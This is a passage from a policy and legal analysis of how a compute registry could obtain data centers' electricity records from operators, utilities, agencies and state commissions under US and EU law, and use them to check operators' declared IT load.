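A compute registry in Ireland still could not use the CSO's copy of the readings. The Statistics Act 1993 restricts the office to statistical uses and forbids it to disclose identifiable information without consent, with narrow exceptions. One good reason for the restriction is that a statistics office depends on the cooperation of many companies and public bodies, which might share less if it passed their records to regulators. The usual argument, that confidentiality encourages candid answers, hardly applies here because the data center operators do not supply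 the readings. The restriction is also a smaller obstacle to a registry than it first appears, because ESB Networks keeps the original readings and a different law could require the company to report them.

### The European Union's database

The EU has gone further than Ireland or the United States in requiring operators to report. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centers with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, half EIA's proposed threshold, and exempts those used only for defense or civil protection. A March 2024 European Commission regulation specifies what operators must send to a European database. The first reports were due that September, and later ones are due each May.

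The reports include the name of the owner and operator, the location, the installed IT power demand and the total energy used. They list the IT equipment's energy use separately, so an official can calculate the PUE. Operators also report a measure of their servers' computing capacity, but it comes from an efficiency test for ordinary servers and is a poor guide to the performance of AI chips. Of the official systems described here, this one collects the information closest to what a compute registry would need.

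The public sees only national and EU-wide totals and averages. The directive requires operators to publish information about their sites, except for trade secrets and confidential business information. The regulation goes further, requiring the Commission and national governments to keep information on individual data centers confidential.

The clause restricts disclosure but, unlike CIPSEA, does not expressly ban using the data for anything but statistics. The EU collects the reports partly to develop a rating scheme for individual data centers, which CIPSEA would treat as a nonstatistical use. An authority that lawfully held the reports could therefore more plausibly compare one with an operator's declaration. An AI regulator without them would need a legal basis for obtaining them. Because operators write the reports themselves, a match would show only that a company had told two authorities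 the same thing.

| System | Source of the figures | Smallest site covered | What the public gets | Could a registry check a named site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Operator | 1 megawatt of IT design capacity | Aggregate statistics | Only with the operator's consent |
| Form EIA-861 (current form) | Utility | No separate figure for data centers | Sales by utility, state and customer class | Rarely, where one site dominates a class |
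| Irish electricity statistics | Grid company's meters | Any metered site the CSO identifies as a data center | Totals | No |
| EU database | Operator | 500 kilowatts of installed IT power | Totals and averages | Possibly, for an authority that lawfully holds the report |

### State reporting laws

CIPSEA applies to federal agencies, so American states can choose their own confidentiality terms. A state reporting bill, such as California's AB 1577, could keep a data center's figures from the public while allowing the state to share them with a federal registry to check declarations. The legislature would need to write that permission into the law. Otherwise, the state agency might conclude that a promise of confidentiality to operators also covered federal requests, as utilities often conclude about their NDAs.

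A registry that relied on state reports would have to combine figures that do not match. Pennsylvania, for example, will collect monthly figures, while another state might ask only for an annual total. Senator Warner's bill, S. 5054, would reduce this problem by setting one national list of figures.

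## By what legal routes could a compute registry obtain the records?

State reporting laws would mostly add figures that operators wrote themselves. To check those figures, a registry needs records that originate with the utility. It could seek them from the operator, the utility, another federal agency or a state commission, or through the Commerce Department's power to survey industries that matter to national defense. As of December 2026, only the operator's consent works reliably without a new law, and an operator that has understated its size has no reason to consent. The defense-survey power may already be able to compel the records, but it is due to expire on December 11. A statute ordering utilities to report would be more dependable than any of these routes.

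### Getting the records from the operator

A registry could ask an operator for its copies of its power contract and monthly bills. The privacy rules in California and Texas don't prevent this, because they protect the customer, and the operator is the customer releasing its own data. The contract is a little harder to share, since its confidentiality clause may also protect the utility's price. The operator could black out the price or ask for the utility's permission.

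An operator could alter a bill before submitting it. Knowingly sending a federal agency an altered bill is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, but the registry would first have to detect the change. The registry would do better to ask the operator for a signed consent that lets the utility send the readings directly. Mortgage lenders already check borrowers' income this way, using a signed form that authorizes the Internal Revenue Service to release a transcript of the borrower's tax return. The lender then compares the transcript with the income the borrower claimed. A registry's form would need to cover every account at the site, past and future readings, and the use of the readings to check the operator's declaration.

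Colocation complicates consent because the landlord may hold the utility account, and a tenant cannot consent on the landlord's behalf. The registry would then need the landlord's signature, and probably also the landlord's measurements of each tenant's power use.

A registry cannot make consent a condition of registration if nobody has to register. Today an agency could attach the condition only to something the operator wants. The Energy Department, which has offered federal land for AI data centers, could put it in its leases, and an agency that buys computing services could put it in its contracts. Those leases and contracts would cover a small share of the large clusters. For the rest, Congress would have to make registration compulsory. A company could not then refuse by claiming a right against self-incrimination, because the Supreme Court has long held that corporations do not have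 one.

Even compulsory registration would not give the registry the bills of an operator that never registered. To find such an operator, the registry would have to get records from the utility.

### Ordering the utility to provide them

Congress could require every utility to report its large customers on a fixed schedule. It could also let the registry demand particular records by administrative subpoena, a written order that an agency issues without first asking a court. Agencies have only the subpoena powers that Congress gives them, so a registry created by executive order would have none of its own and would have to rely on another agency's power to collect information.

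The EIA might be able to obtain the records under the 1974 act that lets it question major energy consumers. The act also covers businesses engaged in "any phase of energy supply", according to the March letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), and that plainly includes electric utilities. EIA could in principle order utilities to report each large customer's peak demand, collect the answers without a CIPSEA pledge, and pass them to the registry for official use. However, the act limits such orders to what EIA needs for its own functions, so EIA would have to want the figures for energy policy, with the registry as a second user. EIA would also need White House approval of the form, and its current plans point toward confidential statistics.

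If Congress gave the registry its own subpoena power, the test for using it would be easy to meet. It comes from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), in which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with a court decree. The companies called this a fishing expedition. The Supreme Court upheld the order and said that an agency may check whether companies are obeying the law even if it does not suspect them of breaking it. A demand is valid if it meets three conditions:

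- The inquiry is within the agency's authority.
- The demand is not too indefinite.
- The information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

Suppose the registry asks a utility for the 300-megawatt campus's monthly peak demand over the past year. If the registry's statute requires it to verify declarations, the request is within its authority. The request is also definite enough, since it covers twelve numbers for one address, and peak demand is relevant to a declared IT load. The utility could much more easily resist a demand for "all documents concerning data centers" or for the price of the power, which has little to do with the number of chips.

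The utility must also have a chance to object before anyone penalizes it for refusing. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for six months without a chance to ask a neutral official whether the demand was proper. The court did not object to the duty to keep the register, and it suggested that an ordinary subpoena would solve the problem because the owner could challenge it before complying. Most federal agencies already work this way, since they cannot enforce a subpoena themselves and must ask a federal court to order compliance. *Patel* makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries, which might include electric utilities, but a registry would gain little from relying on it.

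Scheduled reports raise fewer difficulties than surprise demands. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report their customers' large cash transactions to the Treasury. A law that made utilities report every customer above 50 megawatts would have much the same structure, because a business would be reporting its own dealings with a customer, and it would also reveal undeclared sites.

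The data center has weaker rights than the utility when a registry demands the utility's records. In *SEC v. Jerry T. O'Brien, Inc.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission did not have to tell the target of an investigation when it subpoenaed someone else's records. A registry could therefore get a data center's readings from the utility without the data center knowing, unless a statute or the utility's NDA required notice. Congress can require notice even where the Constitution does not. In 1978 it gave individual bank customers the right to advance notice of many federal demands for their records, with 10 days to object, or 14 if the notice came by mail. A similar rule for data centers would delay a registry by only about two weeks.

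A reporting law should cover publicly owned utilities too, since cities such as Santa Clara run their own. Congress has more freedom to regulate a city when the same rule applies to private companies in the same business, so the law would be safest if it treated all utilities alike.

### Borrowing from another federal agency

Existing law lets one federal agency give records to another. This route is limited mostly because federal agencies have few records that would be useful to a compute registry. FERC holds planning files and can request entries from PJM's large-load registry, EIA holds survey answers, and Commerce presumably still has replies to a 2024 survey of AI developers.

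The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose certain business information "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". That information includes a company's trade secrets, operations, processes and expenditures. A data center campus's peak demand is plausibly about its operations, and its electricity bill is certainly an expenditure. An offender faces a fine and up to a year in prison, and must lose their job. The Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors, says the government must prove that the employee knew the information was confidential. That knowledge would seldom be in doubt if the utility had marked the record confidential.

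The act applies to federal staff, so it does not stop a utility or a state commission from sharing records with a registry. It is debatable whether Congress meant "disclosure" to include passing a record to a colleague in another department. But the wording is broad, and an employee who could be fired and jailed for a violation will want to know which law authorizes the transfer.

In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court explained what counts as legal authorization to disclose records covered by the Trade Secrets Act. Chrysler, as a government contractor, had to file reports on the makeup of its workforce, and it sued when the government planned to release some of them to the public. The Court ruled that companies cannot sue under the Act itself, though they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to disclose. It also ruled that a regulation can authorize disclosure only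 if Congress gave the agency power to make rules on the subject and the agency followed proper procedure. The Labor Department's regulation failed because it rested on a general law about how departments manage their own files. A registry would therefore need a statute, or a regulation that a statute clearly supports, and could not rely on a memorandum between two agency heads.

Section 3510 of title 44, part of the Paperwork Reduction Act, governs information sharing between agencies in general. The U.S. Code's *Cooperation of agencies in making information available* (2018) allows an agency to give another agency information it obtained through a "collection of information" if the disclosure is "not inconsistent with applicable law". OMB's director may also order an agency to share, which could help if the agency were merely reluctant.

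Section 3510 permits a transfer if no other law forbids it, and the Trade Secrets Act forbids a disclosure unless some law authorizes it. The better reading is that section 3510 is itself that authorization, though a cautious lawyer could argue that the two provisions are circular. On the better reading, section 3510 gives way only to laws about particular kinds of data, such as CIPSEA and the duty of secrecy that covers what FERC's staff learn while examining a utility's books.

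Section 3510 also may not cover records collected from fewer than ten respondents, because a "collection of information" generally has to meet the same ten-respondent threshold that triggers OMB approval. Answers to an EIA form would qualify, but a single entry that FERC had requested from PJM might not, nor might a contract that one utility filed in one case. FERC would need another source of authority to share such records. CEII has its own procedure for federal employees, but contracted capacity and metered demand probably are not CEII.

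When an agency shares data under section 3510, its secrecy rules still apply to the data, as they do when FERC shares CEII. The receiving agency's staff must also follow their own agency's secrecy rules, as if it had collected the data itself, according to FindLaw's *Cooperation of agencies in making information available* (2024). These provisions restrict disclosure but don't mention use, so the registry would have to check the law governing each record to learn whether it could use the record to question a declaration.

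OMB can also name one agency to collect information on behalf of several, under section 3509 of title 44 of the U.S. Code. It could have EIA send utilities a single form that served both EIA and the registry, as long as EIA did not promise to use the answers only for statistics. But the registry could not collect the same information itself while the arrangement lasted, so it would depend on EIA's schedule and choice of questions.

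### Making an agreement with a state commission

State commissions hold the unredacted contracts, and nothing in federal law prevents them from sharing one with a registry. But a commission could sign a sharing agreement today only if its state's law allowed the transfer, and in a state like Utah it would probably have to amend its own rules first. The agreement would have to specify who may read the contracts, whether the registry may use them to check declarations, and how the registry would handle public requests for copies.

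Congress may be unable to order state utility commissions to cooperate with a registry. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal gun law that made local police chiefs run background checks on handgun buyers, holding that Congress cannot conscript state officers to carry out a federal program. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended this "anticommandeering" rule to a federal law that barred most states from legalizing sports betting. The Court held that Congress cannot order a state legislature to enact a law or to refrain from enacting one.

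A command to send sealed contracts to a federal registry looks much like the one in *Printz*, since state employees would be searching their files to help enforce a federal law against private companies. But *Reno v. Condon* (2000) supports the opposite conclusion. In that case, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal law limiting how state motor vehicle departments could release or sell drivers' personal information, over South Carolina's objection. It reasoned that Congress was regulating the states as owners of databases, not requiring them to regulate their own citizens. In *Murphy*, the court added that the anticommandeering rule does not apply when Congress regulates an activity that both states and private parties engage in.

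Someone defending a registry law could rely on *Condon*. Utilities and commissions hold copies of the same contract, so a law requiring every holder of a large-load contract to file it would apply to private companies and states alike. The argument is weaker because the law in *Condon* restricted the release of records, while a registry law would compel it. The court also stressed that the states did not have to help enforce federal rules against private individuals, and a registry's purpose is to help enforce such rules.

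Other decisions leave the question open:

- *Printz* itself did not decide whether Congress may require states merely to report information.
- *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982) upheld a law that made state utility commissions consider certain federal standards for electricity rates. The court reasoned partly that Congress could have taken over the whole field and left the commissions with nothing to regulate.
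- *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023) confirmed that Congress may make state courts keep and send in records connected with their cases. Commissions act much like courts when they rule on a contract, so the same reasoning might cover them.

After *Murphy*, federal courts also disagreed about a federal law that bars states from prohibiting their officials from sharing people's immigration status with federal authorities. A registry that depended on a mandate to commissions would probably face years of litigation. A subpoena for one existing file would be easier to defend in court. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that a federal drug agency's subpoena power overrode an Oregon law that required a court order before the state released prescription records. But the court decided the case on the conflict between federal and state law, and did not have to consider commandeering.

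Congress could instead pay states to take part, for instance by giving energy planning grants to those that agree to share. It could also avoid the constitutional problem by getting contracts directly from utilities, since every contract in a commission's files came from a utility that a federal law can reach. The commission can add its own work, such as an audit of a customer's hourly consumption or testimony on whether a project is real. Those are worth asking for, but a registry doesn't need to fight a constitutional case over them.

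### The Defense Production Act and Commerce's 2024 proposal

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president steer industry toward the needs of national defense. Because this requires knowing what industry can produce, the act also lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, and inspect books and premises. Presidents have delegated much of this power to collect information to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security sends mandatory surveys to companies in industries such as shipbuilding and electronics.

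The Biden administration used this power for AI on January 26, 2024, when the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most capable AI models. In September, the bureau proposed in the Federal Register to make such reporting permanent. The proposal would have covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or who acquired or built a cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, with machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second.

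That cluster threshold is close to what utilities call a large load. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common for training, so about 100,000 of them would reach the threshold. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 70 megawatts. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

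After receiving a company's quarterly notice, the bureau would have sent it questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 to correct an incomplete reply and 7 to clarify a point. A company that dropped below the threshold would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. The bureau planned to use an OMB approval it already had for its industry surveys, which would have avoided the months of paperwork that EIA is going through for its new survey.

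The proposal was detailed but included little about clusters. The topics it listed for the bureau's questions were a company's training activities, its security measures, who held the finished models and how those models performed in safety tests. The list left out the location and computing power of clusters, although President Biden had asked for both in his order. The bureau could have added those questions, since the list was not exclusive. But the proposal did not call for electricity records or for any check with a utility.

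The comment period for the rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) closed on October 11, 2024. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, and Commerce appears never to have finished the rule. A federal rulemaking tracker still listed it as a proposal in February 2026.

Trump's decision removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change the statute, which comes closer than any other existing power to what a registry needs. A president could order the survey again and extend it to utilities, because the act applies to "any person". The bureau could then ask each utility for the name, address, contracted capacity and monthly peak of every customer above 50 megawatts.

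A court might still find the request unlawful, because the information must be necessary or appropriate for administering the Defense Production Act. Administering the act includes studying whether American industry can support national defense. The bureau argued in 2024 that the armed forces and their suppliers will need advanced AI, so the government must know who can build it. The act's definition of national defense also covers energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure, which would help justify questions to utilities. A single study of how much power AI clusters use would probably satisfy a court. A permanent registry is harder to defend, because its main purpose would be to catch false declarations and because the Supreme Court has become suspicious of agencies that find large new powers in old laws.

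The act's strong confidentiality rule would reassure operators but might hinder a registry outside Commerce. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government may not publish or disclose its answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm national defense. The simplest solution would be for Commerce to run the registry.

The maximum fine for ignoring a Defense Production Act survey is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A 300-megawatt campus spends that much on electricity in about 33 minutes at $60 per megawatt-hour. A pending House bill, H.R. 7688, would raise the fine to $100,000, or about five and a half hours of electricity. The Defense Production Act also allows up to a year in prison for willful refusal, which executives would probably take more seriously.

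The survey power may also lapse soon. Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list the survey power among the exceptions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of its August stopgap spending bill, moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the president signed the stopgap act on September 2. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times since 1950 and will probably do so again, but it let the act lapse in October and November 2025. H.R. 7688, which would extend the act to September 2031, left committee on a 41 to 0 vote in April but had no Senate counterpart as of mid-August.

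A lapse might not end the survey power at once. The section that creates the power lets the president use it while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". A company could argue that the two extra years expire too, since that section would itself expire. Commerce seems to be continuing its surveys in the meantime. Newsroom America reported in November that the Pentagon and the bureau would survey about 500 manufacturers on 3D printing.

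### Would the government have to pay for the secrets?

An operator that has to reveal its expansion schedule could argue that the government has taken its property. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

Monsanto made pesticides, and to sell them it had to give the EPA its research on their health and environmental effects. The EPA could release some of this research and could use it when judging rivals' products. Whether that was a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed the research over:

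- Before October 1972, the law promised no secrecy, so the court found no taking.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, the law expressly protected trade secrets. Monsanto had reasonably relied on this, so a later disclosure or use that broke the promise could be a taking.
- After September 1978, the law told companies how the EPA would use and release their data. Monsanto had accepted those terms in return for the right to sell its products, and the court found no taking.

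Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the EPA from using the data. It could only claim compensation afterward.

The takings argument is weak against a registry that keeps its records secret. A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't know it, and letting one government office read it doesn't change that. The risk that officials will leak it is not itself a taking. The year-by-year schedule has the best claim to be a trade secret of all the power records the registry wants, but even the schedule loses value as the building goes up.

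Operators have a stronger takings argument if the registry publishes what it collects. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies give the state their full ingredient lists, which the state could then publish. The state, citing *Monsanto*, argued that the companies had accepted the terms by doing business there. Three judges wrote separate opinions and did not agree on all the reasons for the outcome. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers, and said that selling an ordinary product is not a special privilege that the government can grant in exchange for someone's property. Running a data center is also an ordinary business, so Congress should not assume that operators give up their rights to their secrets simply by staying in it.

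Whether operators could object to later uses of their records depends largely on what the statute promised at the start. If it says from the outset that the registry will use power records to check declarations and may give them to certain agencies, an operator can hardly claim that it expected otherwise. If it promises complete secrecy and a later Congress allows disclosure, operators would have the claim that Monsanto had for the years after 1972.

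A promise of confidentiality also helps the registry resist public requests for the records. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act protects commercial information that its owner keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether information loses protection without such an assurance. A registry would be wise to give one that covers only public release, so that it can still use the records for enforcement.

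### Which route fits which record

No route reaches every record. The table shows what each could supply, assuming that Congress renews the Defense Production Act.

| Record | Operator | Order to the utility | Another federal agency | State commission | Defense Production Act survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load request and grid study | Yes, its own copy | Yes, with a new statute | Parts that FERC holds, often as CEII | Seldom has it | Arguably |
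| Electric service agreement | Yes, perhaps without the price | Yes, with a new statute | Seldom has it | If state law allows | Arguably |
| Meter and billing data | Yes, or by consent | Yes, with a new statute | Seldom has it | Seldom has it | Arguably |
| Entry in PJM's registry | Partly, through its own records | Yes, if the statute also covers grid operators | FERC, if it has asked for the entry | Only under PJM's terms | Arguably, from PJM |
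| EIA answers under CIPSEA | With consent | No | No | No | No |
| PUE, chip numbers and ownership | Yes | No, the utility rarely knows | Seldom has it | Seldom has it | Arguably, from the operator |

A registry could obtain the records most useful as a check through an order to the utility, but it would have to get the rest from the operator. An enabling statute would need to provide for both.

### What an enabling statute would have to say

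Maksimov argues that reporting needs a statute because an agency's plans can change with its leadership and budget. Her proposal, which concerns energy planning, would have operators break down their consumption by equipment, cooling, on-site generation and type of AI work. A registry could use most of that, but Congress could leave out the split between training and inference, which would be harder to justify and almost impossible to confirm from a utility's records.

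The statute would have to settle at least these points:

- **Who reports.** Operators declare their clusters, landlords report their tenants' shares, and utilities report every customer above a stated number of megawatts. The duty should cover public and private utilities, competing retailers, and grid operators, including ERCOT. Affiliated buildings on neighboring lots should count as one site.
- **Which records.** Utilities report the customer's name, the address, the contracted capacity for each year, the monthly peak and energy use, and any on-site generation they know about. Operators add PUE, chip numbers and ownership. Nobody has to report prices.
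- **A duty to disclose.** The law should say that utilities "shall" report, not that they "may", and that no NDA, tariff or state privacy law excuses them. It should also protect a utility that complies from a lawsuit by its customer.
- **Subpoenas.** The registry can demand further records about a particular site. The recipient can go to court before it faces a penalty, and the operator normally gets notice and a short time to object.
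- **Transfers from federal agencies.** The law should name FERC, EIA and Commerce and authorize them to share, which would satisfy the Trade Secrets Act. It should say whether this overrides FERC's duty of secrecy about audits and the confidentiality rule in the Defense Production Act. It should leave CIPSEA alone.
- **State commissions.** They may share, and Congress can pay them to, but the statute should not depend on it.
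- **Purpose.** The registry may use the records to verify declarations and to penalize false ones. Without this, officials could spend years arguing about what a subpoena or transfer was for.
- **Secrecy.** The records are exempt from public release, the law lists the other agencies that may see them, and staff who leak them face criminal penalties.
- **Paperwork.** Congress exempts the registry's forms from the Paperwork Reduction Act or sets a deadline for approving them.

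## If the registry had the records, could it compare them with declarations and act on a mismatch?

A registry with clear statutory authority could compare utility records with declarations, because no general federal law stops an agency from matching records about companies. Acting on a mismatch would be harder because some records come with limits on use, the operator can respond before it pays a penalty, and a mismatch in power figures usually has several innocent explanations. A file combining every site's records would also need more protection than the separate records do now.

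### The federal matching rules

In 1988, Congress amended the Privacy Act to regulate comparisons between government databases. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the amendment as a law about programs that use individuals' data. Under the text in the U.S. Code, a compute registry would fall outside it. The law defines an "individual" as a US citizen or permanent resident, which excludes companies. It defines a "matching program" as a computerized comparison that either concerns federal benefits, such as checking whether someone qualifies for a payment, or uses federal personnel or payroll records. Comparing a data center's megawatts with its declaration would involve neither federal benefits nor those records.

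The registry's files would probably name some people, such as the engineer who signed a declaration. Most of the Privacy Act's other rules apply to files that an agency searches by a person's name or identifying number. A registry that searched its files by company and address would largely avoid those rules.

The matching rules are still a good model. Before one agency gives another its records for a match, the two must sign an agreement specifying the purpose, the legal authority, each data element, and when the recipient will destroy the records. The recipient may not copy the records or pass them on unless a law requires it or the match depends on it. An agreement lasts at most 18 months, with a possible one-year renewal. The agency supplying the records must stop if it has reason to believe that the recipient is breaking the terms.

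The agency also cannot cut off someone's benefits just because two databases don't match. It normally has to verify the information independently, tell the person what it found, and give them 30 days to reply, unless another law or regulation sets a different period. It can act sooner if waiting might endanger public health or safety. A compute registry could adopt these rules by regulation. The verification step would be especially useful because a gap between two power figures usually has more than one possible cause.

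Without a general matching law, the terms attached to each record matter more, and these vary widely, from California's rules on meter data to Utah's on sealed contracts. The registry would therefore have to label every figure with its source and permitted uses. If an inquiry began with a figure that officials were not allowed to use, the operator's lawyers would eventually find out and might get the case dismissed.

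### What has to happen before a penalty

The Constitution generally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government makes it pay a fine, and sometimes to a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in in-house proceedings. A penalty for a knowingly false declaration closely resembles a penalty for fraud, so a registry that fined operators by itself would probably face the same objection.

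The Court approved a way around the problem on June 4, 2026, when it ruled eight to one for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) against AT&T and Verizon. The FCC had ordered the companies to pay penalties over their handling of customers' location data, and they argued that a jury should have decided the matter. Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) calls the decision a significant sequel to *Jarkesy*. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, explains that an agency may find a company liable and assess a penalty without a jury, provided the company does not have to pay until after a new jury trial. The FCC's factual findings carry no weight at that trial, and according to another firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), the FCC cannot use an unresolved order against the company in the meantime.

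Justice Thomas dissented. The FCC's orders had told the companies to pay within 30 days, and he thought the majority was punishing them for obeying an order they believed was binding. A registry could avoid that confusion by stating on each order that payment is not yet due. *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, a post on the academic law blog Notice & Comment, points out that the Court relied partly on an explicit statutory right to a jury, so Congress would also need to write the jury trial into the registry's law.

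A registry that might have to prove its case to a jury from scratch needs to collect records it can show in court. Meter readings are suitable because they are the customer's own data. But if a landlord's meter covers several tenants, showing the readings to one tenant could reveal something about the others, so the court would have to limit who sees the readings.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator declares 300 megawatts of IT load at a campus with a contracted capacity of 500 megawatts. The campus's highest metered demand over the past year was 310 megawatts.

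To compare these figures, an official has to estimate how much of a site's power reaches the computing equipment. A 2025 NERC white paper, attached to *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E* (Eubanks, 2025) in a Missouri utility case, puts the share at 60 to 95 percent and credits that range to unnamed industry experts. The white paper also notes that IT equipment generally accounts for at least half of a site's energy, so the true range may start below 60 percent.

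The published range gives an IT load of 300 to 475 megawatts when applied to the contract (500 × 0.60 to 500 × 0.95), and 186 to 295 megawatts when applied to the meter. The declared 300 megawatts is at the bottom of the contract's range, so an official might suspect that the operator is hiding equipment. But it is slightly above the meter's range, which suggests that the operator has declared more than it uses.

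Neither figure proves that the declaration is false. The contract limits how much power the campus may take from the grid but does not show how much equipment is there. The meter shows how much power the site took at its busiest time, when some of the machines may have been idle or not yet switched on. The declaration form also has to define "IT load". If the term means the capacity of the installed equipment, an honest operator will often declare more than the meter suggests. If it means the highest load the equipment has reached, the declared and metered figures should be closer.

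Several ordinary facts could explain the gap:

- The contract may rise in yearly steps. If the campus is entitled to only 350 megawatts this year and reaches 500 later, this year's figure is compatible with 210 to 333 megawatts of IT load, and the declaration fits comfortably.
- The operator may have reserved spare capacity because getting more later could take years.
- Other companies may share the site. The operator might lease halls with room for 300 megawatts of equipment while its landlord holds the 500-megawatt contract and rents the remaining halls to someone else.
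- The site may generate some of its own power. With 65 megawatts from gas turbines behind the meter, it would be using 375 megawatts in total. At a PUE of 1.25, that is exactly 300 megawatts of IT load.
- The operator may have moved work elsewhere. Maksimov notes that data centers can shift demand between sites when energy prices rise, so a low peak at one campus does not mean that it has few machines.

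A dishonest operator could produce the same two figures. If the campus had 200 megawatts of turbines running and a PUE of 1.1, it would use 510 megawatts, about 464 of them for IT load. The declaration would then leave out about 164 megawatts of computing equipment.

Meter records are more useful for detecting understatement than overstatement, because power draw proves that equipment exists, but a site may also have equipment that draws none. But the published range is so wide that, even without any turbines, an operator with a true IT load of 295 megawatts could declare 186 and blame the difference on inefficient cooling. The missing 109 megawatts could power about 155,000 Nvidia H100 chips, counting only the chips' own power use. A registry that relied on the published range alone would therefore detect only very large understatements.

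### Which further record helps most?

Knowing the PUE narrows the range most, as long as the registry also has a figure for how much power the site generates for itself. The table shows how the estimate for the invented campus changes as the registry gets more data.

| What the registry knows | Estimated IT load at the peak |
|---|---|
| Metered peak of 310 MW | 186 to 295 MW |
| Metered peak and 65 MW of on-site generation | 225 to 356 MW |
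| Metered peak and a PUE of 1.25 | 248 MW |
| Metered peak, on-site generation, and a PUE between 1.2 and 1.3 | 288 to 313 MW |
| Metered peak, on-site generation, and a PUE of exactly 1.25 | 300 MW |

Including the turbines makes the range wider but more accurate. Using PUE without them gives a precise answer that is wrong by 52 megawatts. All three figures also have to describe the same hour, so an annual average PUE would not be enough.

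An operator calculates PUE from its own reading of the IT load, so the registry could ask for that reading, with the time of each measurement. It would have to specify where to measure. Many data centers can conveniently measure at the output of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery system that keeps machines running through an outage. But the white paper that Eubanks attached reports that AI data centers commonly leave their computing equipment off the UPS, and in those buildings a reading there would miss most of the AI chips.

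In shared buildings, the registry also has to ask the right company. NERC's *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026), a draft guide for grid engineers, distinguishes hosting sites from wholesale sites. The owner of a hosting site also owns the servers and rents out computing. At a wholesale site, customers own the servers, and the building's owner provides space, cooling and power. The UPS at a wholesale site may belong to the building's owner, to the customer, or partly to each, so a tenant that owns every chip in a hall may still have to ask its landlord how much power they draw.

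Missouri regulators have considered making operators report PUE. Geoff Marke, a witness for the state's consumer advocate, proposed that large customers send the figure each year to the utility Evergy, which would publish the results in one report. Eubanks, who manages engineering analysis for the state commission's staff, did not oppose an annual report but warned that PUE could mislead without clear requirements for collecting the data. She wanted any reporting rule to refer to a technical standard. A registry would need such a standard even more than Missouri does, because it would use PUE to accuse companies of making false declarations.

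Even with a good standard, the operator being checked supplies the IT reading. It could hide equipment by reporting a high PUE and claiming that cooling used the power. Inspectors could test that claim against the cooling equipment on site or check the operator's internal meters themselves. Evergy now requires high-speed monitoring at large customers' sites to measure their effects on the grid. Those recordings might also show the rapid swings in power use typical of AI training, which would help identify the type of site but would not separate IT load from cooling.

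Utilities may soon hold more of these details. NERC's May 2026 alert came with a questionnaire on data centers, meant to improve the industry's knowledge of how they develop and operate, according to MRO's *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations*. MRO is one of the six regional bodies that work with NERC.

### Connecting an account to an operator

Before comparing power figures, the registry has to know that the utility account and the declaration describe the same equipment. This is hard when the account is in the name of an LLC that the declaration does not mention. The federal government can offer little help in identifying the LLC's owner, because in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States from a rule that would have made most LLCs report who owns them.

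Matching by name would therefore miss many pairs and create some false ones, so the registry would have to rely mainly on location. Eubanks recommended that Evergy file a digital map of the equipment serving each new large customer, along with evidence that the customer controls the site. With such a map, the registry could match an account to a declaration even if they listed different names.

Location is not enough to match utility records to a declaration when one campus has several accounts or one account serves several operators. If the invented campus had two accounts with peaks of 200 and 110 megawatts, an official who found only the larger one would wrongly conclude that the operator had overstated its size. Adding the two peaks could overstate the campus's peak demand, because they may have occurred on different days. The utility would have to add the readings hour by hour and report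 the highest total.

For shared sites, the registry would have to work from the total. Suppose three tenants declare 150, 90 and 20 megawatts of IT load in use at the peak hour. At a PUE of 1.25, their combined 260 megawatts would require 325 at the meter. If the meter recorded 450 and the landlord had no other explanation, someone would have left out about 100 megawatts of IT load, but the meter could not show who. The registry would then need to look at the landlord's own measurements of each tenant.

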